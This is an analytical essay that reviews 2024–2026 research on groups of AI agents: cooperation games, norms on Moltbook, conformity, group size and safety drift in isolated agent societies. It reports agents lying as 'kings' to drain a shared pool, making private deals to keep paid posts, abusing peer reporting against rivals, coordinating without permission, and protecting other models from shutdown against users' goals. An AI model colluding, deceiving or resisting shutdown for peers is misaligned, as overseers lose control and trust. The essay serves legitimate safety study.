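The 2024 experiment had one malicious agent, which played once and left. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) kept selfish agents in groups of five for 20 rounds. It counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, which is a low bar. Groups of only Qwen Plus agents never cooperated when they could not communicate. But when one Qwen agent joined four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all five could communicate, the group cooperated 99.5% of the time.

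Mixed groups of five different models were less robust. With an elected manager who could punish and reward players, they cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen. When the mix also included Grok 3, the other model that tended to withhold, both drifted toward giving nothing by the end. The researchers conclude that a group can restrain one defector but not two. Their results suggest that the cooperators matter too, since cooperation fell by at least 9 points even in the mix with Qwen but not Grok.

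Cooperation also depended on whether messages were public or private. In groups of identical models with no manager, average cooperation was 59% without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% when all messages were private. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages than with none. The agents at the cocktail party could also talk only in private, but their conversations came before the game and could be about anything.

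Larger groups may be more vulnerable to selfish agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that group welfare collapsed for every model as the share of selfish agents grew. It also simulated cultural evolution, in which strategies compete and spread. Selfish strategies came to dominate groups of 64 in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) found lower cooperation throughout a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma when some agents persistently defected.

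*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games. It notes that people usually start out fairly generous and give less in later rounds. The 2024 games were also too short to show whether the party agents would follow this pattern.

### Norms on Moltbook

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied norms outside the laboratory in *MoltNet*, which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook during the site's first month. They concluded that communities converge on norms and enforce them. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether typical posts from each group showed a clear norm. The model found a clear norm in at least one group in 130 of the communities (68.8%).

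These norms are recurring styles of post, a weaker idea than a shared belief about how to behave. More than half of all posts in the data came from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, and the judge counted groups of these spam posts as norms. The posts contained a fixed block of code, which the researchers used to check the judge's accuracy. This check shows that the judge could recognize an obvious template, but not that it was right about subtler conventions.

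The evidence of enforcement also comes from the spam. In communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the scheme, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared even in communities that the spam hadn't reached. Agents therefore objected to unwanted behaviour, but the study did not test whether their objections reduced it. There is reason to doubt that they did, because 65.6% of posts received no comments and Li and colleagues found that agents barely adapted to one another.

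Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. They identified instructions by keywords such as "run" or "should", and cautionary replies by keywords such as "unsafe" or "risky". Posts about running software are likely to attract talk of risk anyway, and the researchers had no data on whether any agent changed its behaviour.

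Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents abused simple peer-reporting schemes to remove competitors, though schemes that tracked each agent's reliability worked better.

### When one agent has more power

Players in the 2024 game all had the same options. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when players' options differ, using a design from an earlier experiment with people. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever they left then doubled, up to $120. If each took $15, the pool would stay full. But an agent that took an extra $3 gained 25 cents that round, while each of the others lost 75 cents. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed.

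Borah compared this game among equals with three others. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took, but had the same $30 limit. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
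|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of these six models always preserved the pool among equals, but only GPT-4o always did so under a king. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of five other models in the study, matched GPT-4o. Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on every question of a separate test, yet its pool lasted only one round under a king.

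The agents had no shared history and could not talk to or punish one another. A community with established norms might restrain a king better, but neither Borah nor Lai and colleagues tested this. Unequal power can also support cooperation, as it did in Seyedin and colleagues' mixed groups with elected managers. Those managers could fine or reward other players from a limited budget, whereas a king could empty the pool. But when the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models made private deals to win or keep it.

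## The risks the authors named and the research they called for

The money games tested how a group responds to one selfish agent, but Lai and colleagues expected communities of agents to raise many other problems. They ended their paper by calling for research on how to grow free-formed collectives, how these collectives develop, how to use them, and what risks appear only in groups.

The authors draw their ideas for using collectives from social policy. A government can change people's incentives or contacts without scripting their conversations, and the authors think researchers could do the same with agents. Their example is connecting distant agents, as in the writing exercise.

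### Four obstacles

Large collectives need a lot of computing power, partly because agents have to reread their histories. If each round adds 1,000 words to an agent's history and the agent reads all of it once a round, it reads 465,000 words over 30 rounds and about 45 million over 300, nearly 100 times as many. The authors expected longer context windows to help and pointed to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens (pieces of words). They gave Claude 2.1's limit as 20,000 tokens, but Anthropic had announced 200,000, so they probably dropped a zero. Liu and colleagues found that longer memory can also change behaviour, often making agents less cooperative.

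Researchers also don't know how to steer a group toward useful behaviour without prescribing it. The authors start from research on people that links innovation to decentralized networks connecting different local clusters. They predict that centralized AI groups "likely will (not) manifest the same benefits", and the brackets leave it unclear which outcome they expect. Chen and colleagues' leaderless groups wrote more varied proposals than their groups of experts, but the two kinds of group differed in more than leadership.

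Mixing models from different companies is another difficulty, because they learn from different data and human feedback and so may have different norms. The authors hoped that mixed groups would be more inventive, but worried that the models would clash, deceive one another or show bias against unfamiliar partners. Potter and colleagues' results suggest that mixed groups are more varied but somewhat less cooperative.

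The fourth obstacle is trained positivity. The authors think constant praise makes conversation less efficient, and note that disagreement can help human organizations innovate. They ask whether agents should become kind through trusted relationships instead of having kindness imposed in training. Their experiments can't separate these two sources of kindness, because the party agents were agreeable before they met. If trained positivity explains the generosity in the money games, removing it could weaken the protection the authors hope to build on.

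### Proposals for safety

Lai and colleagues propose that a community could acquire "immunity" to bad behaviour. Agents that had learned good norms from one another would resist a harmful newcomer, even in situations no designer foresaw. The authors suggest this might help reduce existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Their evidence is the infection experiment, where the benefit was much less consistent for Claude 3 than for Claude 2.1.

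*Evolving AI Collectives* also suggests that well-behaved agents could alert human overseers when they meet a dangerous one. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI and Anthropic agents coordinated without permission during cybersecurity tests, as Anderson (2026) describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and as of late August there was no public evidence that any of them had reported another. Anderson thinks these agents may already have been misbehaving when they made contact, so they are a poor guide to what well-behaved agents would do.

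Loyalty could also stop agents from raising the alarm. A team led by Potter, one of the 2024 authors, found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that models sometimes acted against users' goals to protect other models. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that the effect was stronger when the models had worked together well. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired.

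*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) covers these problems more broadly. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, in which agents cooperate against people's wishes. Anderson quotes its warning that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The 2024 paper treats cooperation as a sign of a healthy community and does not list collusion among its risks. But the trust that makes agents generous in a money game could also make them worse at monitoring each other.

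The authors call for ways to keep people involved, with agents gathering feedback from humans as well as from other AIs. They also call for research on how well the agents' values fit with human ones.

The authors also say in the abstract that they discuss "cross-moderation", in which agents would moderate one another. They never specify a procedure for it, so it is unclear who would judge a complaint or how anyone would catch a false one. These details matter because misaligned agents can abuse simple reporting schemes, as Ye and Steinhardt found.

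### How a community could go wrong

A community might never develop norms against harmful behaviour. If harmful agents then became a majority, newcomers would learn from them. A few harmful agents could also do damage if they held central positions, because an agent that talks to everyone can pass a false belief to the whole group. Borah's games with a "king" show how quickly unequal power can end cooperation, although the king controlled a pool of money and had no special influence over beliefs.

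The authors also argue, by analogy with human groups, that betrayal by a trusted member would do more harm than the same act by an outsider. Agents would presumably be less guarded with a partner they relied on. The infection experiment did not test this, because its malicious agent was a newcomer. A direct test would have been to turn L10 against L1 after their many conversations.

Some behaviours spread only through repeated exposure, which sociologists call complex contagion. One contact can be enough to pass on a cold, but someone might join a protest only after seeing several friends do so. A tight cluster of agents provides that repetition. It can also become an echo chamber, in which agents repeat a model's biases and false statements to each other until these seem well supported. The authors welcome local clusters as a source of variety, so their proposal could encourage the echo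 chambers they worry about.

A possible example comes from Moltbook, where one agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others said they had joined and began writing doctrine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a "consensus hallucination" in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. Role-play explains it at least as well, because an agent can write scripture for an invented religion without treating it as fact.

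A group's goals could also drift. The authors imagine agents that learn from continuous feedback and develop sub-goals that conflict with human values. For example, agents that valued smooth cooperation might start hiding their disagreements from the people overseeing them. No user assigned models the goal of protecting other models, but it is not clear that this goal came from long interaction in a community.

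The remaining risk is that people pass one model's false claims on to later models. A model invents a fact, someone believes it and posts it online, and a company later trains a new model on the post. The new model repeats the claim to other people. Anderson also suggests that accounts of misbehaving groups could enter training data and make later models more likely to form such groups, but does not expect a large effect.

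### Conformity can trap a group

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested what agents do when they can see a majority. They ran groups of 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent read a shuffled list of the others' opinions and then stated its own. It had no memory, even of its own previous opinion. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as tea and coffee.

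They describe the state of a group as m, the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. An even split gives 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows this S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. The majority's influence can cancel out that leaning. If h is 0.2, an agent leans toward the first opinion but is equally likely to pick either when 60% of the group supports the second (m = −0.2).

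The same equation describes magnets, and the researchers used the physics to work out when a group can get stuck on the side it leans against. This can happen if β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than:

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and about 0.43 when β is 3. Stronger conformity can therefore trap groups with stronger leanings.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on the first. Some groups stayed with the second when 70% of agents started with it, and almost all did when 90% started with it. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewables from every starting split. The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion in more than 60% of the opinion pairs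 with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. They tested this by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the calculation correctly distinguished the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of them converted a group of 50 ordinary agents, which kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones left. On a question about energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. The researchers report that a stubborn group of less than 10% was enough in some cases, but 35 agents against 50 is a much larger share.

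In this study, "misalignment" means only that a group ends up against its own usual leaning, whether or not the outcome is harmful. For example, one of the opinion pairs was cats and dogs.

The results support the worry about harmful majorities and show that a majority's influence can last after the majority is gone. They also complicate the idea of immunity, since conformity protects whatever most agents already believe, good or bad. Because agents respond to the opinions they see, they could mistake a minority that posts far more than everyone else for a majority. However, these agents had only a list of opinions to judge by, and agents with memories and reasons for their views might hold out longer. Every agent also saw every other, so the experiment can't show which networks are most vulnerable.

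### Group size can change the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups from two agents to many thousands. The agents played a naming game in which two, chosen at random each turn, each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games. The researchers tested four models and 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". Running a model for every choice would have taken too much computation, so they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, and simulated the games from those probabilities.

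Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where none existed or reverse it. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet their groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Group size | Runs that settled on "African" |
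|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the result depends on how agents respond to their memories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations, such as large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", never reached agreement.

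The table also shows that more than a quarter of the ten-agent runs went the other way. A single run with ten agents, like the cocktail party, could therefore easily mislead researchers about how a thousand agents would behave.

Lai and colleagues suggested that meeting varied partners could reduce agents' biases, as contact between groups sometimes does for people. Flint and colleagues show that interaction can also increase bias, but their groups contained copies of one model, so the study did not test contact between different kinds of agents. They state that by "misalignment" they mean a gap between individual and group preferences, which is separate from misalignment with human values.

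Flint and colleagues found certainty in large groups, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that groups can end up on either side. Different starting points explain much of this apparent conflict. Flint and colleagues' agents began with no history, while the trapped groups began with a large majority already in place.

### Can an isolated society stay safe?

Wang and colleagues make a more sweeping claim. They argue that a society of agents cannot evolve continuously, stay isolated from people and keep its safety, all at the same time. Their proof concerns agents that retrain on their own output:

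1. The agents generate N samples of text, and each agent trains only on those samples.
2. Nobody outside corrects the training, so the society can't gain information about human standards.
3. A behaviour with probability p is missing from the samples with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For example, a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs is missing from about 37% of batches of 1,000.
4. Training does nothing to maintain a missing behaviour, so the behaviour becomes rarer and is more likely to be missing next time.

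If people want the missing behaviour, the society has moved away from their standards. Wang and colleagues measure the gap with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π\* ‖ P<sub>t</sub>) = Σ π\*(z) log[π\*(z) / P<sub>t</sub>(z)]

Here π\* is the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards, P<sub>t</sub> is the society's distribution in round t, and z is a possible output. The gap is large when the society rarely produces what people want.

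The proof's formal conclusion is that isolated societies "typically" become less safe, which does not justify the word "impossible". The fourth step is partly an assumption, and the decline starts only once some wanted behaviour has become rare. A society that can't gain information about human standards could still keep the information it has. It could also keep a copy of its original model and check new versions against it, a remedy Wang and colleagues propose. This needs no new information from people, so isolation alone does not make the decline inevitable.

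Their measure also counts a society as less safe when its answers become less varied, so semantic collapse would lower its score even if every message were harmless.

The researchers also ran two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One updated the model's weights, and the harmfulness of its answers to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The other stored summaries of the agents' conversations, which is closer to the cocktail party. It became vulnerable to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. This is evidence, though from only one small model, that safety can decline without outside correction. The examples from Moltbook are weaker support because the researchers treat the site as closed even though human owners shape its agents.

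Wang and colleagues' proof does not cover the 2024 party, where conversation changed the agents' contexts but not their weights. It also does not cover the human feedback that Lai and colleagues called for, because such feedback would end the isolation that the proof assumes. Wang and colleagues recommend human review and fresh data from outside, but their proof does not show how much would be enough.

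### Reception and a later proposal

ICML said it would publish the reviews of accepted position papers, but a few searches found neither reviews of this paper nor any work that disputes it by name. De Marzo et al. and Wang et al. reach less hopeful conclusions about groups of agents, but neither team cites the paper.

One of the authors returned to related ideas two years later. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that more powerful AI will come from societies of humans and agents, not from a single giant mind. They compare training with human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which agents fill defined roles within institutions, much as a court relies on the roles of judge, attorney and jury regardless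 of who fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

This differs considerably from the 2024 definition, which ruled out pre-assigned roles. The article also puts more weight on conflict and oversight. Its authors want humans to stay involved and believe that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They do not test whether groups with such institutions behave better than groups that form freely.
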